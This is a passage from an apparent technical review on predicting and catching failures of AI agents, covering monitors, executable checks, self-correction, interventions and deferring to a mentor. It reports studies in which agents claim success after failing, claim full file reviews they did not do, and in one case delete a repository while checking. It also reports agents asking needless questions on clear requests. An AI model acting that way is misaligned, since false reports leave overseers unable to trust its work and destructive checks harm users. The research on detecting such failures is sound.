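They then simulated monitors of different accuracy, each deciding after five turns whether to stop a run. Stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had measured scored 0.50–0.55. When a simulated monitor's errors fell mainly on hard tasks, the required AUROC was 0.90–1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2–10 million tokens and helped only at 25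 million.

These thresholds apply to a system that can abandon one task and work on another. Someone who needs a particular task done can't switch, and preventing a database deletion may be worth many false alarms. Replay also can't show how a live agent would respond to a warning or to help from a person.

### Predicting difficulty before the run

Knowing that a task is hard can justify asking for help before the agent has changed anything. For a new task, the difficulty has to be predicted. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts agents' success on unseen coding tasks from the problem statement, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.841 for this method on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.786 when it uses only the problem statement. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary requests because they come without a reference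 solution.

Even these figures may overstate how well the method predicts difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, point out that a predictor can also raise its AUROC by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. In their data from 497 agents, a predictor that rated every task equally hard still scored 0.715. They therefore measured the rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty, after adjusting for differences between benchmarks. Across 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, the correlation was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it did not.

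Difficulty also depends on the model and its token limit. Bulut raised the limit on each attempt from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens for a selection of maths problems. The share of problems solved rose from 0% to 79% for Ministral-3 3B, but stayed at 10–12% for Gemma 4 E4B. A hard task may therefore require more computation with one model and outside help with another.

An agent can also learn to predict its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to how close that confidence was to the final outcome. On ALFWorld, four versions of the training raised the pooled AUROC of first-step confidence from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70. The agent states this confidence before it receives any response to its action. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% belonged to successful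 runs, compared with 20% of all early steps.

The agent had mainly learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps did not detectably improve. But in TextWorld, another text game, similar training raised within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. Hathidara trained each version only once, so the difference between the games may not be reliable. Still, the TextWorld result suggests that training can sometimes teach an agent to recognize a bad attempt early.

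## Checking the environment instead of asking the agent

An executable check provides new information about the environment by running a test or query on it, unlike a monitor that only reads the task, the history or the model's activations.

### What each kind of check can detect

| Evidence | When it is available | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Right after an action | An action that the software rejected | A command that ran but changed nothing |
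| Re-reading the state | After any action | Whether a particular change is there | Everything the agent doesn't re-read |
| File or database comparison | After an action, if a copy of the earlier state exists | All changes, including unintended ones | Whether the changes are the right ones |
| Unit tests | Once the code runs and someone has written tests | Wrong behaviour in the tested cases | Wrong behaviour in all other cases |
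| Simulation | Before the real action | Consequences that also occur in the copy | Differences between the copy and the real environment |

In the postage example, the failed edit produced no error message, but any of the other checks could have exposed it. Reopening the file would show the old code, and comparing it with the earlier version would show that no line had changed. A test that calculates postage for a 500-gram parcel from start to finish would return a price a thousand times too high. A trial run on a copy of the shop would show the same error before any customer paid.

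An error message can also follow an action that worked. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe requests that time out after the server has carried them out. An agent that retries such a payment pays twice. They recommend checking the postcondition, the state the action should have produced, before any retry. Their check can return unknown as well as true or false, because some databases take a while to show a change. It also has to cover every part of the intended result, since a check that only looks for an invoice would accept one with the wrong amount.

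### Why self-assessment is different

When an agent rates its own work, it computes the rating $c$ from the history $h$. For any environment state $s$,

$$P(s \mid h, c) = P(s \mid h)$$

so the rating adds no evidence about the state beyond what the history already contains. Self-assessment can still help when the model has not worked out everything the history implies. Whether a completed sudoku is correct depends only on the numbers in the grid, so a second look can find a mistake. A second look could also remind the shop agent that silence is ambiguous, but the agent would still have to open the file to learn what it returns.

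### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

Early experiments found that models were poor at reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to criticize an answer and then try again. When an answer key stopped the process at a correct answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, the models had to decide whether to keep their answers, and accuracy after two rounds fell to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. The gain with the answer key exaggerates the value of feedback, because the model got extra attempts only when it was wrong.

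*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's self-critique with a program that checks answers reliably. The tasks were making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, planning how to stack blocks, and a disguised version of the block task. In the third column, the program told the model only whether its answer was right. In the last column, the model received no feedback and answered the same question until the program accepted an answer, up to 15 times.

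| Task | One answer | Model checks itself | Program checks | Repeated answers, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Disguised block stacking | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique helped only with ordinary block stacking. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, which explains how self-critique could make results worse. Repeated attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts with feedback, so most of the gain came from having several attempts and a reliable way to recognize a correct answer.

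Newer models gain more from reviewing their answers, particularly when the text contains all the information needed for the check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), one task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and turned 9.3% from right to wrong. The study did not test whether a fresh second attempt would have helped as much as a review.

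Reasoning models often recheck their work without being asked, but they do not necessarily find their mistakes. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ verified an answer, they mostly repeated their earlier reasoning. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also found that most rechecks confirmed the existing result and few identified errors.

Agents can also run commands, so their checks can bring in new evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1. After producing a complete solution, the agents started some kind of check 99.5% of the time. When a check indicated an error, the error was real in 92.7% of cases. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

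### Agents that report success after failing

A false success occurs when an agent claims to have finished a task but the environment state shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models. They accounted for 45–48% of failures on airline and retail tasks. Across all tasks, their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

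On telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also check the state, only 3% of failures were false successes. A second observer may discourage false claims, but telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways too.

In AppWorld, agents report success or failure by writing to a database. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a report. That figure excludes agents that stopped without reporting and two agent designs that always report success when they finish. The four models tested, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier.

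Advani then had five language models judge from transcripts whether τ²-bench tasks had succeeded. None distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges seemed to rely on the agent's wording. Whatever the true outcome, three of them gave runs with confident closing messages completion scores 0.27–0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs where the agent admitted failure.

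The same bias appears when the comparison includes only failed runs. A perfect judge would reject all of them and so have an AUROC of 0.5 for separating false successes from admitted failures. The actual judges scored 0.18–0.30, so they usually gave the false successes more credit. The best judge on the AppWorld test scored 0.54, but this result is less informative because all 200 runs had failed and even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

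A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new τ²-bench tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks, so it probably relies on wording rather than the state of the database.

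### Claims that the agent's own log contradicts

An agent can also misreport what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review a set of files in each of five tasks. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window. The researchers compared each final report with the agent's log and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

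In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate work to subagents led to more complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

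Software can find the unopened files by comparing the log with the list of files, without asking the agent. That comparison does not show whether the agent read an opened file carefully. The rates are not typical of all agent work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reviews after simpler tasks failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

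### When the failure is already visible

Sometimes the agent has the evidence and does not use it. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots in 30 tasks, such as stacking objects or inserting a graphics card. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%.

The researchers gave the final camera images to a judge that had not taken part in the episode. It identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false, using only images the agents had already received. For Codex, the judge used the same underlying model as the agent. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

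These results show that a second assessment can help without a new observation if the existing observations reveal the failure. They also suggest that Advani's judges did so badly because a customer-service transcript mixes evidence from tools with the agent's own account, whereas the final images showed the result directly.

### Checks and self-assessment as triggers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways to make coding agents check their work. They tested seven models on subsets of TerminalBench and SWE-bench Verified. Without extra prompting, the agents solved 55.1% and 70.9% of the tasks. The table gives the range of average gains for each type of intervention, in percentage points:

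| Intervention | TerminalBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent rechecks before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic reviews the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic was another language model, which started with a fresh context and could run its own tests but not edit the work. On one task, an agent's program passed the agent's own tests, but the critic tried an unusual calculation and found a minus sign that broke the required format. The agent then fixed it. The critic raised costs by at most 25%, while the versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised them by 48–76%.

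This comparison doesn't cleanly separate checking the environment from self-assessment, because agents that rechecked their own work could also run tests, and the critic was a different model from the agent. Some of the critic's advantage may come from not sharing the agent's assumptions.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared rules for when an agent should retry. Their agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message while simulated tools produced timeouts, partial changes and delayed updates. At the highest fault rate, an agent that retried after every error succeeded in 64% of 25 runs and repeated an action in 72%. When the software checked the state before retrying, the agent succeeded in every run and repeated an action in 20%. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that retried after a failed check,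 because each retry could duplicate an action.

That experiment compared a state check with an error message, not with the agent's confidence. Confidence alone would often be a poor trigger. Kaddour and colleagues proposed sending low-confidence work to human reviewers and accepting the rest, but their confidence scores for finished code were hardly better than chance, so reviewers would receive a nearly random selection.

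*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that coding agents' confidence in individual requirements matched their correctness well when it reflected a concrete check, such as a passing test, but could be wrong before the agents had run tests. None of these studies compares failed checks with low confidence as triggers for the same response, such as one restart, so they do not show how much better one trigger is than the other.

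### The limits of checks

A passing check is only as informative as its coverage. Suppose 70% of an agent's solutions are correct, and a test passes all of those but also half of the wrong ones. A pass then raises the probability that a solution is correct to

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82$$

so 18% of the solutions that pass are still wrong.

An agent that writes its own test may repeat its mistake in the test. The shop agent could test `shipping.py` with a made-up weight of 0.5 kilograms instead of calling `weights.py`. The test would pass because it shares the code's false assumption. *DeployBench* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that install software from research papers. The agents reported success in 60 of the 102 failed runs that they ended themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran a meaningful check in every failed run they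 ended themselves, but the check had the wrong target, was too weak or missed a requirement.

A check can also damage the work. On one task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with an extra instruction to check deleted a repository to prepare for another test and did not restore it properly. The agent without that instruction succeeded. Another agent left test content on a live website. A check that only reads the state avoids this risk.

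Many goals have no complete executable test. Software can check that a game starts but not that it is enjoyable, so Zhang and colleagues used human raters for visual and interactive tasks. Even when a test is possible, someone has to define success for each task. Wang and colleagues note this drawback of letting the surrounding software decide when an agent should stop, and add that many agent frameworks instead let the model's output influence the decision.

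Checks on individual steps can miss that the whole task failed. A robot may grasp and place every block but put one in the wrong position. Bai and colleagues added checks for grasping and placing, which agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Task success stayed at 73.3% when failed actions were reported to the agent and fell to 66.7% with automatic retries, four fewer successes in 60 episodes. Only 2 of 32 attempted corrections recovered a failed grasp. The checks did not reliably change how often agents falsely claimed completion either, which happened in 14 of 16 failures without the checks and 13 of 16 with them.

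### Checking before an action

A check afterwards comes too late if the action deletes a database that has no backup. Some systems therefore check an action before carrying it out. *StateMirror* (2026) lists the conditions that a coding agent's action assumes, such as the existence of a file, and compares them with the workspace. If $\phi(a)$ is the set of conditions that action $a$ assumes, the problem set is

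$$H(a,s) = \{\,q \in \phi(a) : q \text{ is false in state } s\,\}$$

An action has a false premise if this set is not empty. The shop agent's command assumed that its search text appeared in `weights.py`. Searching the file for that text before running the command would have revealed the extra space.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested checks of this kind on shell commands and code edits. The checks take microseconds to milliseconds. Some are exact and raise no false alarms, while others cover only some possible errors. An edit is easiest to check when it includes the text it is meant to replace, because software can compare that text with the file.

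### Using uncertainty to decide when to check

Running every possible check after every step would be slow and expensive, so an uncertainty score could help decide which ones to run. Let $p$ be the probability that something is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check detects it, $L$ the loss that early detection would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth running if

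$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose a set of tests takes two minutes, detects 80% of errors and saves an hour of later work when it finds one. Running the tests is worthwhile if the probability of an error is above 2/(0.8 × 60), or about 4%. After the shop agent's silent edit, the probability is 40%, so the tests would save 19 minutes on average. But if the agent is 99% confident that there is no error, it would estimate a saving of half a minute and skip them.

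*Self-Verification Dilemma* argues that reasoning models should check more where errors are likely and less where earlier evidence supports high confidence. For agents, this approach fails when that confidence rests on a false belief. It is safer to use the type of action to decide when to run quick checks. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), for example, the software checks proposed actions that would change data or hand the task to someone else. It discards those that break a rule and prompts the model for another proposal.

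An agent could therefore always reopen a file after a silent edit, and use its uncertainty score only to decide when to run checks that take a lot of time or compute, such as a full set of tests or a review by a critic. It should also stay open to evidence that contradicts a confident belief. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* found that agents that automatically refused to revise claims above a fixed confidence level could no longer fix real bugs they had missed.

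Check results can in turn improve the uncertainty estimate. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose combining them with the tool's response and the run's history, then using the estimate to decide whether to retry, wait and check again, ask a person, or stop. They have not yet tested this.

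## What happens when a warning stops, restarts or hands over a run

A warning predicts what will happen if the agent carries on, but not what will happen if it stops, undoes its last action, starts again or hands the task to someone else. Each of these can turn out better or worse than carrying on, so whether the warning improves the run depends on the response.

### The gain from intervening

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the intervention advantage as the gain from acting now over continuing. For a history $h$ and an intervention $i$, it is

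$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where $Q$ is the expected value of the outcome minus any costs.

Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handover to a stronger agent subtracts 0.05. Continuing is then worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 in both runs. In one of them, the stronger agent would succeed 90% of the time, so a handover is worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75. In the other, the agent has deleted a file that the task requires, so nobody can succeed and a handover is worth −1.05. The best choice is to hand over the first run and quit the second. A better-calibrated risk score wouldn't distinguish the two runs, because 82% is the correct risk for both.

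### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a critic to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, but there were only 21 of these, so part of that score may reflect which of them were hard.

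The researchers then let the critic intervene whenever it put the risk of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. In the rollback version, the software undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the warning version, the action went ahead, but the agent received a message that the critic predicted failure and that it should reconsider. The researchers ran both versions with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities. The table shows success rates, with the lowest and highest of the four results in the last column:

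| Benchmark and model | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
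| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the best version for each row, the critic's effect on success ranged from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 2.8. The critic never raised success on HotpotQA or GAIA, the two benchmarks it was trained on. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but it was the best of four results and close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

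### When an intervention does more good than harm

Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the intervention, $r$ the share of those failing runs that it rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is the share of runs rescued minus the share spoiled:

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $p(r+d) > d$, so the intervention helps only if

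$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates for Qwen3-8B in a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, where $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold failure rate is therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula gives a gain in success rate of 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56 = 4.5 points. If the agent failed only 40% of the time, with the same $r$ and $d$, the intervention would lower the success rate by 0.60 × 56 − 0.40 × 12 = 29 points.

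The pilot's result had to agree with the formula, because the formula only counts rescued and spoiled runs. The evaluation on all 202 tasks was a better test. Qwen3-8B gained 1.1–2.8 points there, which was in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. The estimate of $d$ was also rough, since an agent with an 11% success rate solves only five or six of 50 tasks.

Some rescues and some spoiled runs would happen without any intervention, because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. On HotpotQA, choosing the better of two completed runs would raise Qwen3-8B's success from 57% to 68%, so a second run succeeds on about a quarter of the tasks that the first one failed. These chance changes cancel out in $\Delta$ on average, but they inflate both $r$ and $d$.

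Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring all three rates on 50–100 tasks before deploying an intervention. The rates have to come from the same agent and the same kind of task, since both affect the result.

### Why good runs failed

In every spoiled HotpotQA run that the researchers traced, the critic intervened within the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. One question asked for the Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen3-8B immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". When the critic intervened three times, the agent answered in Chinese characters, which did not match the expected English spelling.

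MiniMax often got stuck in repeated interventions until it ran out of steps. The share of its HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. After recalibration, the critic intervened 2.7 times per task for MiniMax and 0.7 times for GLM.

Interventions timed by the critic worked only slightly better than random ones. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B succeeded 51% of the time when the critic triggered interventions and 49% when they occurred at random with the same frequency. The best threshold raised success to 54%, and allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%, but both were below the 57% it achieved without interventions. Intervening later doesn't always help. On ALFWorld, late rollbacks lowered Qwen3-8B's success from 5.8% to 4.3%.

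A more informative message did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the suspected problem, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how much rollback could improve results on HotpotQA with a perfect critic. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0–7.7 points. Perfectly choosing the better of two completed runs would add 6.7–11.0 points but require a second full run. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that restarting after a run worked better than pausing to replan during it. Better timing may matter more for interventions that give the agent new information, such as a failed test, but Vasudev and colleagues did not try these.

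### Training a monitor on the effect of intervening

Ordinary records of agent runs can't show what an intervention would have achieved, because each run contains only the action taken. Zhang, Wan and their co-authors obtained the missing outcomes by replaying ALFWorld runs to a chosen step and, from that same step, separately trying letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

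A high predicted risk of failure was a poor reason to hand over a run. At the points where a trained predictor put the risk above 70%, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48%.

The researchers measured each policy's regret, the average value lost compared with the best option. They trained two monitors with the same inputs and type of model. The one that learned to predict failure had a regret of 0.513, while the one that learned to predict the value of a handover had a regret of 0.094. Recalibrating an agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

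Those comparisons used an ideal expert. The researchers then tested monitors on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over:

| Policy | Runs handed over | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Predict failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predict the outcome of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

Predicting the outcome of each option led to fewer handovers and more successes. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. Failures were so common that, on the researchers' scale, this policy scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start.

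The advantage depends on having a useful intervention. It was small on maths and question-answering tasks, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer and try again. Trying both a handover and continuing roughly doubles the work of collecting data, and the method needs an environment that can be replayed. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, running only a quarter of the additional trials preserved 92% of the gain.

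### Handing over to a person

None of these experiments handed a run to a person. Lin and colleagues describe the general rule from research on learning to defer, which is that a system should hand over when its own expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. An uncertain agent should therefore keep going if the available helper is no better at the task.

For a task worth $V$, let $q_A$ be the agent's chance of success from the current state, $q_H$ the helper's chance from the same state, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. The advantage of a handover is then

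$$(q_H - q_A)\,V - c$$

Suppose completing the postage change is worth 60 minutes of a programmer's time and an interruption takes 10. After the silent edit, the agent has a 58% chance of success, and a programmer who takes over at that point has a 95% chance. The handover is worth (0.95 − 0.58) × 60 − 10, or about 12 minutes. A week later, the shop has overcharged hundreds of customers. The agent now has a 5% chance of putting everything right and the programmer a 30% chance, so the handover is worth (0.30 − 0.05) × 60 − 10, or 5 minutes. That is less than half as much, even though the agent's risk of failure has risen from 42% to 95%.

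The timing of an intervention matters when an agent can take irreversible actions. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which is not. Waiting can provide more evidence that the agent needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible step in the meantime. The failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied usually left little time to wait.

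The programmer who takes over also has to find out what is wrong. They inherit the shop's files and a history that seems to show a successful edit. Anyone who trusts that history could repeat the agent's mistake, so the programmer needs time to inspect the files, and that time is part of the effort a handover requires.

### Asking a question

An agent can also ask for information and then continue the task itself. According to Lin and colleagues, this suits ambiguous requests, because the user knows what they meant. In one proposed method, the agent chooses the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent, and asks it only if the expected reduction justifies the interruption. Asking is less useful when the user may not know the missing fact either. The shop agent, for example, should read `weights.py` instead of asking the shop's owner what the file returns.

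Agents may ask for clarification far too often. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), the models asked a needless question on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. For example, they asked which draft the user meant when the context already made that clear. The researchers ran the study in a laboratory with a stand-in for human oversight, though blinded human annotators agreed with the stand-in's verdicts.

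Suppose 10 of 100 requests are ambiguous, and an agent asks a clarifying question for all 10 and for roughly 85% of the other 90. It asks about 87 questions, of which 77 are needless, so the user has good reason to turn the questions off.

That rate doesn't show how often the models ask when a request really is ambiguous, and an agent can also ask too rarely. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which robots carried on despite being uncertain about what they saw or what was physically possible. They point out that a model may produce a useful uncertainty signal without using it in its decisions. Better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve that problem.

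### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Theoretical work gives a stronger reason for deference by showing that an agent can avoid disasters nobody knew how to describe in advance if it asks for help at the right times. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized reinforcement learner with a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

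The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It selects hypotheses from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected hypotheses.

In the shop, suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to kilograms and 40% to grams. With $\beta = 0.5$, it considers only kilograms and changes the price. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both, and changing the price looks bad in the worst case, while reopening the file is safe under either hypothesis.

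To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

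Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the deletion of the shop's database. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

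Here $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the hypothesis that the world works as it really does, except that all reward stops once $E$ happens. If $w_E = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.99999$, the guarantee is 99%.

The proof relies on the fact that, until $E$ happens, this hypothesis predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no observation can count against it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it among the hypotheses it considers. Any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers, even if nobody has told it that deleting the database is bad.

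The guarantee holds only if the agent's hypotheses include the true world, the true mentor and the hypothesis about $E$, and if rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of hypotheses, and the results about performance and deferral give no time limit. The theorem covers only unprecedented events, so it would not rule out another failed edit in a shop that has already had one.

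### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that copies a demonstrator. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the learner can practise on repeated, separate runs, but this imitator works in an environment that never resets, where a mistake may have permanent effects.

The imitator keeps a probability for each possible model of the demonstrator and considers every model that is not too improbable compared with the leading ones. A parameter $\alpha$ sets that limit, and a smaller $\alpha$ includes more models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

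Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the demonstrator would change the price with probability 0.9 and reopen the file with probability 0.1. The other predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The lower values are 0.2 for changing the price and 0.1 for reopening the file. They add up to 0.3, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.7. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

Let $w$ be the probability that the imitator initially gives to the true demonstrator, and $\theta_t$ the probability that it asks at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among the models taken seriously with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, and that

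$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking falls towards zero. As long as the true demonstrator stays in the set, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely. This last result also assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond the same way whoever chose the action.

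The bound on the sum is far too large to be useful in practice. With $w = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.00001$ and two actions, the true demonstrator stays in the set with 99% probability, but the bound is about $5 \times 10^{19}$. In a small simulation, the imitator needed much less help. It started with about half a million models and learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

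### Why a confident mistake escapes the guarantees

Both theories centrally assume that the truth is among the possibilities the agent takes seriously. A neural agent that is confident in a wrong belief can violate this assumption. If the shop agent gives kilograms a probability of 99%, it ignores grams and changes the price, even if it is pessimistic with $\beta = 0.95$.

Asking for help when models disagree has the same weakness. Suppose five networks trained on the same demonstrations each give a price change a probability between 97% and 99%, and give the remaining probability to the programmer reopening the file. The lowest probabilities for the two actions are 97% and 1%, which add up to 98%, so an imitator using these networks would ask for help only 2% of the time. Unlike the theory, training several networks does not guarantee that the set includes a correct model.

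Another problem can arise when the demonstrator knows something the imitator does not. In the theory, the demonstrator's actions depend only on the history that the imitator also sees, but a programmer who checks `weights.py` in another window acts on information missing from that history. The imitator still avoids one source of self-delusion, because it learns about the demonstrator only from the demonstrator's actions, not from its own.

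*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm that also asks the mentor when the current state is too far from every recorded state paired with the action the agent is about to take. Like a novelty score, this trigger could catch an agent in an unusual situation but would probably miss the original postage error. The paper also proves a limit on how often the agent asks.

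Pessimism helps the shop agent only if it still assigns a realistic probability to the unit being grams after the empty reply. If the agent learned from past runs that such edits fail 40% of the time, it would have a reason to reopen the file, which takes much less effort than asking a person.
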